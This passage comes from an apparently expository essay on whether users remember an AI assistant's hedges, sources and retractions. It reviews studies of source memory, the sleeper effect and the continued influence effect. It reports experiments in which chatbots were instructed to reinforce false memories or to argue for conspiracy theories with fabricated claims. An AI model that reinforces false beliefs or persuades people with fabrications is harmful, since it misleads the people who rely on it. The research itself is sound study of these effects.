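A similar loss for hedges would leave users able to tell "interferes" from "doesn't interfere", but not "probably interferes" from "definitely interferes". The comparison is biased in favor of negation, however, because the researchers kept the word "none" out of every story, so people could have rejected it because it looked unfamiliar. Memory was also weak overall, with only 55% correct on the other test sentences. Patson and Husband cite older work showing that people remember negated statements less clearly than affirmative ones.

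### How a hedge differs from a label

The labels in these experiments had several advantages over a hedge. They appeared alone on the screen or in a different colour, and participants expected a memory test. "Probably" takes a fraction of a second to read, and few users try to memorise it. But participants had to learn the status of dozens of statements that meant nothing to them, while a user may ask one question about their own medicine and care a great deal about the answer. A d of 0.43 could therefore be too high or too low for real conversations.

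"Uncertain" also has a different meaning from most hedges. In the trivia experiment, half of the uncertain statements were true and half were false, so the label favoured neither answer, whereas "probably" favours the claim. Remembering "probably interferes" as "interferes" is therefore a less serious mistake than remembering "uncertain" as "true", at least if the assistant's hedge was well judged. Forgetting a hedge would be about as harmful as forgetting an "uncertain" label only if the hedged claims were wrong about half the time.

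People have to store a label and the statement it applies to separately and then link them, but a hedge is part of the sentence, so readers may build it into the meaning. Someone who reads that the supplement "may interfere" with their medicine might remember "there's a risk with that supplement". This affirmative statement already includes the doubt, much as "conservative" already implies "not liberal". If readers do this, they could remember hedges much better than labels, even if they couldn't say afterwards whether the word had been "may", "might" or "probably".

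Readers seem more likely to do this for risks than for ordinary facts, because English has a noun for a possible harm. "The bridge was probably built in 1890" has no such noun, and the date is the easiest part to store. A study could test the two possibilities by showing people the same claims in three versions, one plain, one with "probably" in the sentence, and one with "uncertain" printed after it. If people store hedges as tags, they should forget the hedge at similar rates in the second and third versions. If they build hedges into the meaning, they should remember the hedge longer in the second version, especially for claims about danger.

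## What happens when users forget that a claim came from an AI?

A user who has forgotten the word "probably" may still be careful with the supplement claim if they remember that it came from an AI. This protects them less than remembering the hedge would, because they would doubt everything the assistant wrote equally, but it can still help a lot. In Sadi and colleagues' count, about 36% of hedged answers were right, compared with about 56% of all answers. A user who remembers only that the claim came from an AI, and who knows how often AIs are right, would give it a 56% chance of being true. A user who thinks the pharmacist said it might put the chance above 90%.

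People in experiments often lose track of a claim's source within a week, and sometimes within ten minutes. Whether this makes the claim more believable depends on how much the source had lowered belief to begin with, and telling people that an AI wrote a text seems to lower it very little.

### How people work out where a claim came from

According to the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, people usually infer the source of a memory from its qualities, such as what they saw and heard, where and when it happened, how they felt, and what mental work they were doing. For example, someone who remembers a voice and a shop counter will conclude that a pharmacist told them about a supplement, but if they remember wondering how to phrase the question, they will conclude that they asked an AI assistant.

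When such details are not enough to tell sources apart, people rely on how familiar the claim feels or how easily it comes to mind. They also consider who would say it. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, give the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

This kind of inference will often correctly identify an AI assistant as the source. A person who takes most of their health questions to ChatGPT can guess that the supplement claim came from there without remembering the conversation. But an assistant's answers all share a window, a typeface and a tone, so the details that identify the assistant do little to distinguish one conversation from another. The user may be sure that the claim came from ChatGPT but not know whether ChatGPT hedged it.

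### AI ideas that people took for their own

*The AI Memory Gap* reports a test of source memory a week after people had worked with a chatbot. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. People came up with half of the ideas and half of the sentences themselves and took the rest from the chatbot.

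About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the sentence itself, had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work, so few had any reason to keep notes.

| Where the idea and the sentence came from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
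|---|---|---|
| Both from the person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Idea from the AI, sentence from the person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Idea from the person, sentence from the AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Both from the AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

*Estimated chance of naming the source correctly a week later.*

The 37.7% is worse than a coin toss. When people had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they usually claimed the idea as well. The source-monitoring framework would explain this by people remembering the effort of writing and taking it as a sign that the idea was theirs too. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 in these cases, about the same as when both the idea and the sentence came from the AI, and they were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

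The researchers also used a multinomial model to separate memory from guessing. When people recognised an item, they truly remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had forgotten where an idea came from, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time. Someone guessing every time at that rate would have correctly attributed 43% of the chatbot's ideas, so the lower observed figure of 37.7% suggests that people's own sentences misled them.

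Even these scores may overstate how well people remember, because the test showed them the sentences. More than half of the participants said the style of a text, such as its tone or its British or American spelling, sometimes helped them decide. A user trying to remember what they heard about a supplement has no text to examine.

The result applies most directly to users who put an assistant's answer into their own words. Someone who wrote to a friend about the supplement might later remember the message better than the answer it was based on. But the experiment used ideas anybody might have had, such as promoting eco-friendly materials, and few people would think they had discovered a drug interaction. Users are more likely to credit the claim to a leaflet, a website or the pharmacist, and the experiment didn't include sources like these as options.

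People can also mistake an AI's suggestion for something they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The rate of false memories on those five details was 36.4% among people questioned by a language-model chatbot, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. The rate was 26.8% with a scripted chatbot, 21.6% with a written survey, and 10.8% for people who were not asked the misleading questions.

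A week later, the rate of false memories in the language-model chatbot group was 36.8%, so they had not faded. The control group's rate had risen to 20.4%, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 26 points to 16. Some participants may have trusted what they took to be a police chatbot over what they had seen. They would then have misjudged whom to believe rather than misremembered where the information came from.

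*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found that people had more false memories of an article after discussing it with a misleading chatbot than after reading a misleading summary. The study provides little evidence about hedges because the chatbot stated the important falsehoods plainly, and none of the five conditions compared hedged falsehoods with plain ones. In the paper's example, the chatbot told a participant that there was "indeed" a camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, and hedged only its speculation about what the camera had "likely" captured.

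### Source labels that people forget in ten minutes

Bell, Mieth and Buchner tested memory for outside sources, which is closer to the supplement case. They showed 122 students 80 statements about invented products, for example that a brand of mini pretzels contained only organic ingredients. Half of the statements had a red label reading "Advertisement", and half had a blue label naming an independent product-testing institute. The students rated how credible each statement was, given its content and source. They then memorised digits for about ten minutes before an unexpected memory test.

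The students had seen each label one second before its statement and had used it in their ratings. Even so, when they recognised a statement, their chance of remembering its label ranged from 0.02 for implausible advertisements to 0.37 for plausible statements from the institute. In a second experiment, with 111 students and some unlabelled statements, the range was 0.00 to 0.24.

The labels' effect on belief shrank as well. On a scale from −3 to +3, students first rated plausible statements at 1.37 when they came from the institute and 0.66 when they were advertisements. Ten minutes later the ratings were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap narrowed because students believed the institute's statements less, while their belief in the advertisements barely changed. In the second experiment, students trusted unlabelled statements about as little as advertisements. This suggests that the "Advertisement"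 label had little effect on belief, so forgetting it would not make students believe the advertisements much more.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a user trusts an assistant less than an anonymous source, forgetting that a claim came from the assistant will make the claim more believable. If they trust the assistant more, which may be why they asked it, forgetting will make the claim less believable.

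Students who had forgotten a statement's label tended to guess that it was an advertisement if it seemed implausible. Users may do something similar with AI, crediting strange claims to the assistant and sensible ones to a more reliable source, such as a pharmacist. Language models' errors tend to sound plausible, so users would then be most likely to credit a more reliable source with the false claims that most need a reminder of where they came from.

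### The sleeper effect

When people believe a message less because of its source and later forget the source, they may come to believe the message more without any new evidence. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, trace this idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared the opinions of soldiers who had seen an Army propaganda film with those of soldiers who hadn't. The difference was larger nine weeks after the film than five days after it, although the effect of a persuasive message normally fades.

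Hovland and his colleagues first suggested that people forget an untrustworthy source sooner than the message. But in 1951, Hovland and Weiss found that most people could still name the source at the later test. They proposed instead that the source and the message become dissociated, meaning that people remember both but no longer think of one when they think of the other. Hovland, Janis and Kelley wrote in a 1953 book that people "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

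Asking a user "who told you that?" won't help if they have forgotten the source. If they remember the source but no longer connect it with the claim, the question may bring the assistant back to mind, along with some of the doubt. In an early experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a doubted message fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time when the researchers reminded people of the source just before the later test, and rose by 0.11 when they didn't. Both changes could be due to chance.

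Later studies found worse memory for the reason to doubt than Hovland and Weiss did. Kumkale and Albarracín found only 11 sets of results that reported how many people remembered the reason. In ten, fewer than 9% of people could recall or recognise it at the delayed test, and in the other, 36% could. Belief tended to rise more where fewer people remembered. Most of these tests asked people to recall the reason unprompted, so they don't show whether people had forgotten the reason or it just didn't come to mind.

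#### Why the effect was hard to find

For decades, researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. In 1974, for example, Gillig and Greenwald found no rise in belief in seven tests with 656 people. Gruder and colleagues then argued in 1978 that many experiments could not have produced the effect. The message has to be persuasive, the reason for doubt has to cancel its influence completely at first, and people have to stop connecting the two while the message still has some influence. When Gruder's team met these conditions, belief rose.

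*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes 17 experiments designed to find a procedure that reliably makes people believe a message more after a delay, when they have been given a reason to doubt it. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a screen, and the delay was the number of other screens before a question about the message. When the reason for doubt came after the message, belief rose on average by 0.065 standard deviations, a tiny but statistically reliable increase. When it came before the message or with it, belief did not rise. Results varied even between nearly identical experiments, with a rise of 0.31 in one and 0.04 in another.

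The seventeenth experiment used Gruder's long message against a four-day working week, with a six-week delay. Belief rose by 0.30 when the reason for doubt came after the message. The most reliable procedure had people pick out the message's main arguments, then read the reason for doubt and immediately rate how trustworthy the source was.

Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the doubt act like two opposing messages that fade at different speeds. A little algebra shows what this requires. Suppose that the message raises belief by m points and the doubt lowers it by c, and that after the delay a fraction p of the message's effect and a fraction q of the doubt's effect are left. The combined effect is m − c at first and pm − qc later, so belief rises only if

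c(1 − q) > m(1 − p)

Belief rises over time only if the doubt's effect shrinks by more points than the message's effect does. In a hypothetical case, a message raises belief by 20 points, and after two weeks half of its effect remains but only a quarter of the doubt's does. Belief will have risen over those two weeks only if the doubt initially lowered it by more than 13.3 points, or two-thirds of the message's initial effect.

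A typical hedge is probably weaker than that. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges removed about a quarter of the system's influence, which here would be 5 points out of 20. The reader's belief would then be 15 points above its starting level on the first day and 8.75 points above it two weeks later. Because belief falls, there is no sleeper effect. But a reader of the plain claim would have gone from 20 points to 10, so the gap between the two readers would have shrunk from 5 points to 1.25. The hedge would have lost three-quarters of its effect, and researchers who looked only for rising belief would miss that loss.

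#### What the meta-analysis found

Kumkale and Albarracín found this closing gap on average when they combined 72 sets of results, with an average delay of 18 days. Agreement with doubted messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but so did agreement among people who had seen no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. Researchers call this a relative sleeper effect, because the doubted message gains only in comparison with the trusted one.

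Belief in the doubted message rose more than this under particular conditions:

| Condition | Doubt came before the message | Doubt came after the message |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| People saw the message more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic mattered little to them | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Topic mattered to them | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| They knew little or a moderate amount about it | −0.06 | 0.05 |
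| They knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

*Average change in agreement with a doubted message over time, in standard deviations.*

Kumkale and Albarracín explain that people who can and want to think about a message absorb its arguments, which then last. Doubt raised after the arguments can cancel their effect, but it fades sooner than they do. Mazursky and Schul's experiment with a car advertisement fits this explanation. Belief rose by 0.59 among people told to imagine driving the car and think about the arguments. It fell by 0.26 among people who weren't given these instructions, although the fall could be due to chance.

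The pattern is less general than it looks in the table, because the three conditions overlap heavily. Ten sets of results had both a topic that mattered to people and a doubt that came after the message. Nine of those come from Gruder's experiments or the 1988 repetition of them, and most used the same message about the working week. The reasons for doubt in these experiments were also much stronger than a hedge. Some participants read a note that the message's conclusion was false, which is closer to a retraction. Across the whole meta-analysis, such notes led to a later rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for an unreliable source.

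### Would doubts about an AI wear off like this?

An "AI-generated" label doesn't seem to create enough doubt for a sleeper effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message GPT-4o had written supporting one of four little-known policies. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100.

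People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Doubt about the label doesn't explain this, since 94.6% of those who were told that an AI had written the message believed it. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

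Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions only right after people read the message, so their experiment can't show what happens later. It does show that forgetting this label would have barely changed people's opinions. A label without the word "expert" might have created more doubt. Older people's support rose about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was human, which suggests that the label made the message less persuasive to them.

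Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. In a third, people who knew an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

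What people say about AI authors may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI text changes their minds. Gallegos and colleagues make the related point that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their opinions. A user might tell a friend that they don't really trust chatbots and still avoid the supplement because of what one said.

People who ask an assistant a question also learn the source too early for a sleeper effect. They know it before they read the answer, and in the meta-analysis, persuasion did not rise later when the reason for doubt came before the message. A label below a forwarded text comes closer to the right order, because it follows the message.

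Hedges fit the conditions better in some respects. A caveat often comes after the claim, as "though the only evidence is one small study" did in the supplement answer, and the user cares about their own medicine. But they probably know little about drug interactions, and most hedges are too weak to cancel the claim. The closest match to a hedge in the meta-analysis is Papageorgis's 1963 experiment, in which the text itself included reservations about the conclusion. Agreement later rose by 0.24 for a message saying that people live longer in cities, and fell by 0.09 for one about finding oil. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large rise or a large fall.

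More recent experiments with headlines suggest that belief can rise even when the reason for doubt comes first. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five experiments, all with Chinese participants. In one, 503 people rated headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", some of which began with "Shocking!" The word made people believe a headline less at first. When they rated the headlines again 54 days later, without the word, they believed the ones that had carried it more than they had before. Other experiments found the same after two weeks.

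The rise may be partly due to the truth effect, because people were reading the claims for a second time. It also occurred when the researchers reminded people of the original headline, including "Shocking!" If people had only stopped connecting the word with the claim, the reminder should have restored some of their doubt. If the same is true of an assistant's hedges, a user who rereads the hedge two weeks later might be less cautious than on the first day.

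Stronger hedges come closer to cancelling the claim, as a true sleeper effect requires. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, almost nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If that phrase followed several persuasive paragraphs about the supplement and the user's own medicine, most of the conditions for a sleeper effect would be met. The user might dismiss the claim that day and half believe it two weeks later, whereas with a milder hedge they would probably have believed most of it from the start.

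## What remains of a claim after the assistant takes it back?

Suppose that the day after the user asked about the supplement, the assistant corrects itself and reports that a larger study found no interference with the medicine. The user accepts the correction but two weeks later still tells a friend to be careful. This is an example of the continued influence effect.

An assistant retracts a claim after making it, to tell people that it is false, but hedges a claim while making it, to tell them only that it may be false. The research suggests that a hedge, like a retraction, is very unlikely to remove a claim's influence entirely. But a hedge isn't meant to do that, and one of the main explanations for why retractions fail doesn't apply to hedges, so the failure of retractions doesn't show that hedges fail too.

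### The warehouse fire

Much of the research on the effect uses a story about a warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert made well known in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). People read a series of short messages about the fire. An early one blames it on oil paint and gas cylinders stored carelessly in a cupboard, and a later one says that the cupboard was empty. People then answer questions that don't mention the cupboard, such as why the fire was so intense. Many bring up the paint and the cylinders, even though most can recall the correction when asked about it directly.

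The indirect questions matter because they resemble how a claim comes up in ordinary life. A friend is more likely to ask "would you take this supplement?" than "did the assistant retract what it told you?"

According to one explanation, people who read about the fire build an account of what happened, which researchers call a mental model, with the paint as the cause. The retraction leaves that account without a cause, and many people prefer an account they know is flawed to an incomplete one. People relied on the paint much less when Johnson and Seifert gave them another cause, evidence of arson.

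The other main explanation is that retrieval fails. People store the claim and the correction separately. The claim comes to mind easily because it is familiar, but remembering the correction takes effort. People who don't make that effort still use the claim.

These explanations have different implications for hedges. A hedge leaves no gap, because "the paint may have been in the cupboard" still explains the fire, only less certainly. A user who reads that the supplement "probably interferes" can likewise keep the whole account and be a little less sure of it. So if people resist retractions because of the gap, they should accept hedges more readily, and we can't infer from their resistance to retractions that they ignore hedges.

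If retrieval is the problem, whether users remember a hedge depends on how they store it. Users who build the doubt into the meaning of the sentence will retrieve it with the claim. If they store it as a separate tag, they will have as much trouble retrieving it as they would a retraction, and probably more, since people in the trivia experiment remembered "uncertain" about half as often as "false".

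Forgetting the correction can't be the whole explanation, however. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Americans read mock social media posts about invented politicians. Some faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted, and others faced no accusation. In the second experiment, 517 people rated the falsely accused politicians 0.50 standard deviations lower than the unaccused ones straight after reading. The gap was 0.27 about half an hour later, and still 0.27 two days later among the 402 people who came back.

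Some people might have remembered the accusation and forgotten the refutation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only politicians for whom a participant could say exactly which posts they had seen. The gap after two days was 0.34, so it did not depend on forgetting. The accusation also did not explain any event, so refuting it left nothing obvious unexplained. Cohen and colleagues suggest that accusations take priority in memory and judgement because they arouse negative emotion.

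Stanley and colleagues' qualifiers likewise seemed to lose their effect whether or not people remembered them.

### Can a correction make a claim more familiar?

A correction such as "the supplement does not interfere with your medicine" repeats nearly the whole claim, so the truth effect might make the claim easier to believe.

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik and colleagues told older and younger adults, once or several times, that certain consumer claims were false. Repeating the warning helped older adults remember in the short term that the claims were false, but after three days it made them more likely to remember the claims as true. The researchers thought repetition had made the claims familiar, while the memory of the warning had faded.

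Researchers have since looked for this kind of backfire many times and have rarely found it. It seems most likely when someone first hears of a claim through its correction, because all of the claim's familiarity then comes from the correction. Autry and Duarte (2021) found that corrections of this kind made people rely more on the claim, but the finding rested on one story, and the effect was no longer reliable when they used a wider range of material. Other researchers tested people a week after such corrections and found that the corrections had worn off without backfiring, so people relied on the claim about as much as if they had read nothing about it. There are some signs of backfire when people distrust the correction, though these depend on how researchers measure belief.

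Corrections therefore look somewhat safer than Stanley's qualifiers. At worst, a correction usually leaves people's beliefs as they would have been without it, while people believed Stanley's qualified statements more than if they had never seen them. The strength of the wording can't explain this, because "impossible" is at least as strong as "not". Attention is a likelier reason, since the corrections took up a sentence or more of a report that people were trying to follow, and each qualifier was a word or two attached to a piece of trivia. A "might" in the middle of a long answer is more like Stanley's qualifiers than like a correction.

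### Stories leave more behind than bare verdicts

The form of a claim also affects how much of it remains after a retraction. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated what percentage of analysts rated each of four invented companies positively. Every percentage was equally likely, so the best estimate with no other information was 50. Participants then learned one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For two companies they saw only the verdict, and for the other two they also got a short story, such as several sentences praising the company's leaders.

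There was a 50% chance that the analyst had been talking about a different company. Participants made an estimate under this uncertainty, then learned which company the analyst meant, and estimated again. When it was a different company, the verdict and the story were both worthless, and the right answer was 50 again. The researchers later ran other versions of the experiment:

| Version of the experiment | Verdict alone | Verdict with story |
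|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| No estimate until people knew the verdict was irrelevant | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| People knew it was irrelevant before they saw it | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| People had to confirm that they had read it was irrelevant | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Story in neutral language | 0.8 | 1.7 |

*Average shift from 50, in percentage points, in the direction of an irrelevant verdict.*

People almost completely discarded the verdict alone, but they did not fully discard the story unless it was neutral. In the last row, the difference between the story and the verdict alone could be due to chance.

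The researchers think a story brings similar companies to mind. Reading about brilliant managers makes people think of successful firms, which raises their idea of what a typical company is like. When they learn that the story is irrelevant, they can drop the verdict, but they still have the successful firms in mind. Recordings of participants describing the companies support this, because their tone of voice followed the direction of the discredited story about twice as strongly as it followed the direction of the discredited verdict. People were also more confident in their estimates after a false story, although those estimates were further from 50. About a third of the story's extra effect came from people who said it hadn't influenced them.

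In the third row, a story moved people who knew from the start that it was irrelevant about as far as people who found out afterwards. This suggests that a hedge gains little from coming with the claim, before the reader has started to believe it. In the main version, the story came with a precise hedge, a 50% chance that it didn't apply, and was later retracted, but it still had some effect.

That trace was small, at about four points on a 100-point scale, and people had little reason to care about an invented company. But the conditions also favored the retraction. People gave their estimates within moments, so they had nothing to remember, and they had passed a test on whether they should ignore irrelevant information. If an assistant describes a patient who fell ill after mixing the supplement and the medicine, then withdraws the example, some of the alarm will likely remain. If it had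 said only that there was a 70% chance of an interaction and then withdrawn the figure, less alarm would probably remain.

### When a second conversation corrects the first

The experiments above used written reports and posts. A conversational AI can give a much longer correction and respond to whatever the user believes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

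In the first three experiments, everyone who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time.

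In the first experiment, with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points after the first conversation and fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below the start. On average, the correction removed the misinformation's whole effect, unlike the retraction in the fire story.

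The correction may have worked partly because it replaced the false claim with another explanation. One participant's belief that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction explained that the trails are condensation from the engines. The correction also came from a source that could address each piece of evidence a few minutes after the participant had heard it. An assistant that writes only "Sorry, that was wrong" gives no other explanation and doesn't address the evidence.

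Even so, the first conversation may have had a lasting effect. People who had only heard the AI argue against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. People the AI had misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. The gap of six to ten points could be continued influence, but the correction could also have been less persuasive than a conversation designed to argue against the theory. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group that had the corrective conversation without the misleading one.

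A correction may also miss other beliefs that the false claim led to. When the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, participants became more inclined to believe others it had not mentioned. The corrective conversation dealt only with the false claims in the transcript, and the third rating covered only the original theory, so it did not show whether the correction changed belief in the others. If an assistant's warning about one herbal product has led a user to avoid three others, the user may keep avoiding those three after a retraction that names only the first.

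### Does it matter who makes the correction?

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared corrections from the assistant that made a mistake with corrections from other sources. The 120 participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how far they believed the claim on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, a third of them got a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

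Belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points after Drew's correction, 3.0 after Dr. Kerry's and 2.6 after the web page's, differences that could easily be due to chance. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it had corrected itself and 4.8 when Dr. Kerry or the web page had corrected it. They also rated its expertise higher when it had corrected itself.

The study shows that a chatbot's correction of its own error can immediately change people's minds. It doesn't show how much of the claim's influence remained, because every group heard the claim. Both false claims were common misconceptions, so some people probably believed them before Drew brought them up. The session took about half an hour, and there was no follow-up.

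The gain in trust may not be entirely good for the user. One participant said Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But correcting one answer usually doesn't change the model behind a chatbot, so the chatbot may make the same mistake with the next person who asks. A user who takes a retraction as evidence of reliability could become less cautious about the assistant's other claims, including ones it should have hedged but didn't.

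### How long a change of mind lasts

Neither experiment tested people after a delay, but other researchers have followed up conversations in which an AI argued against something people believed. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who held a misconception about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed it with a language model that had instructions to refute it, some read a textbook-style passage, and some chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 on four occasions:

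| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI chat on another topic | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The corrective conversation lowered belief by 33 points more than the unrelated chat at first, 27 points more after ten days and 18 points more after two months. By that measure, 55% of the effect lasted two months. But belief in the corrected group rose by only five points. About two-thirds of the shrinkage came from the unrelated-chat group, whose belief fell without any correction. The researchers had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time.

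Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found a similar result for mistaken beliefs about investing. People talked with GPT-4o, whose instructions included arguments from finance professors. Afterward, their belief in their strongest misconception had fallen about 30 points more than their belief in a neutral statement, on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who returned ten days later still believed the misconception less than they had at the start.

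Changes of political opinion seem to fade faster. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, a chatbot's effect on moral judgements hadn't faded after two weeks, though only about 50 people took part.

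Shorter corrections may do worse. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in the United States, Britain and Canada in which fact-checks of false beliefs about COVID-19 lost their effect within weeks.

With these figures, the arithmetic of the sleeper effect gives a rough estimate of whether a corrected belief would come back. In Costello's first experiment, the misleading conversation added 13.6 points and the correction took away 19.2. If shares p and q of these two effects remain after some delay, belief is above its starting point only if

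13.6p > 19.2q, or q < 0.71p

Suppose p is 0.4 after a month, as in the political conversations. The false belief would return only if the correction had kept less than 28% of its effect. Corbett and Tangen's corrections kept more than 28% of theirs for two months, so a return looks unlikely, although their topic was different and the beliefs they corrected were much older. But when a brief retraction only just cancels the claim, some of the belief comes back if the retraction fades even slightly faster than the claim.

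### When the assistant discusses a claim without correcting it

All of these lasting corrections came from a model that researchers had told to argue against the belief. In a second experiment with 721 people, Ross and colleagues compared that approach with others. Some participants discussed their misconception with a model with no instructions to correct it, some wrote down their own reasons for believing it, and some did an unrelated task.

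The model that tried to correct people lowered their belief in the misconception by 49 points more than the unrelated task did. The model that only discussed the misconception had no effect on average. But belief rose by at least five points in 27.6% of the people who talked with it, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task and about 20% of those who wrote down their own reasons.

When the researchers asked the model for its own view of these misconceptions, its answers varied between attempts and sometimes endorsed them. So the model may have supported some participants' mistakes. Ross and colleagues also suggest that a conversation partner who takes a belief seriously without disputing it makes the belief seem reasonable.

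This is a concern for hedged claims because they invite this kind of conversation. A user who reads that the supplement "probably interferes" may ask how, what the symptoms would be, and how long to wait between doses. Each answer discusses the claim without confirming or withdrawing it. If these conversations have the same effect as those about the misconceptions, some users will come away surer of the interaction, even though the evidence is still one small study. The comparison isn't exact, because Ross's participants started with a strongly held belief.

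Corrections also seem to teach people little about which other claims to doubt. Corbett and Tangen found no reliable effect on misconceptions that the AI hadn't discussed. In Rani, Danry and colleagues' (2026) *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy on it by an average of 21 percentage points. On new items they judged alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study had no group without AI help, so tiredness or harder items may explain some of the decline, but nothing suggests that people had learned to spot errors for themselves.

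### Is a hedge just a weaker retraction?

A retraction succeeds if it returns belief to where it would have been without the claim, but a hedge only needs to lower belief to the level the evidence supports, which is usually higher. Judging hedges by the standard for retractions makes them look less effective than they are.

Suppose a plain claim about the supplement would raise a user's belief by 20 points, but the evidence justifies only 12. A good hedge would remove 8 points, and a good retraction all 20. A retraction that removes only 16 leaves the user 4 points too confident, while a hedge that removes only 5 leaves them 3 points too confident. The hedge leaves a slightly smaller error even though it lowers belief less than a third as much as the retraction does.

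The continued influence effect shows that reasons for doubt can be clear, recent and well remembered and still not have their full effect, though it doesn't show that hedges fail. A hedge's gentler wording doesn't protect it from this problem, and the experiments with discredited stories suggest that presenting the doubt together with the claim isn't enough to prevent it either.

A hedge might also make a later retraction easier to accept. A user who read "probably" has a less fixed account of the facts to revise than one who read "definitely", and may have kept in mind that the supplement could be harmless. Musolff's experiments can't show whether this happens, because no group was first told that a story was certainly relevant and then told that it wasn't.

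## Do hedges survive when an answer is repeated, summarised or saved?

Instead of relying on memory, a user who needs the supplement answer again two weeks later may open a saved note, ask the assistant to summarise the old conversation, or ask a new question that the assistant answers partly from its stored memory. The text they read is often a language model's rewrite of the original answer. If the rewrite left out "probably", rereading it won't bring the doubt back, and may even do harm, since someone who half remembers a hedge could well trust the written version over their own memory.

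Most models researchers have tested strengthen tentative statements more often than they weaken firm ones. The evidence is good for rewritten sentences and short texts, but weaker for assistants' stored memory, where the experiments used people's statements rather than an assistant's hedges.

### A hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had copies of one language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, play a version of the telephone game. Each copy received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which saw only what the previous copy had written. After 100 relays, the model wrote a final version for a human reader.

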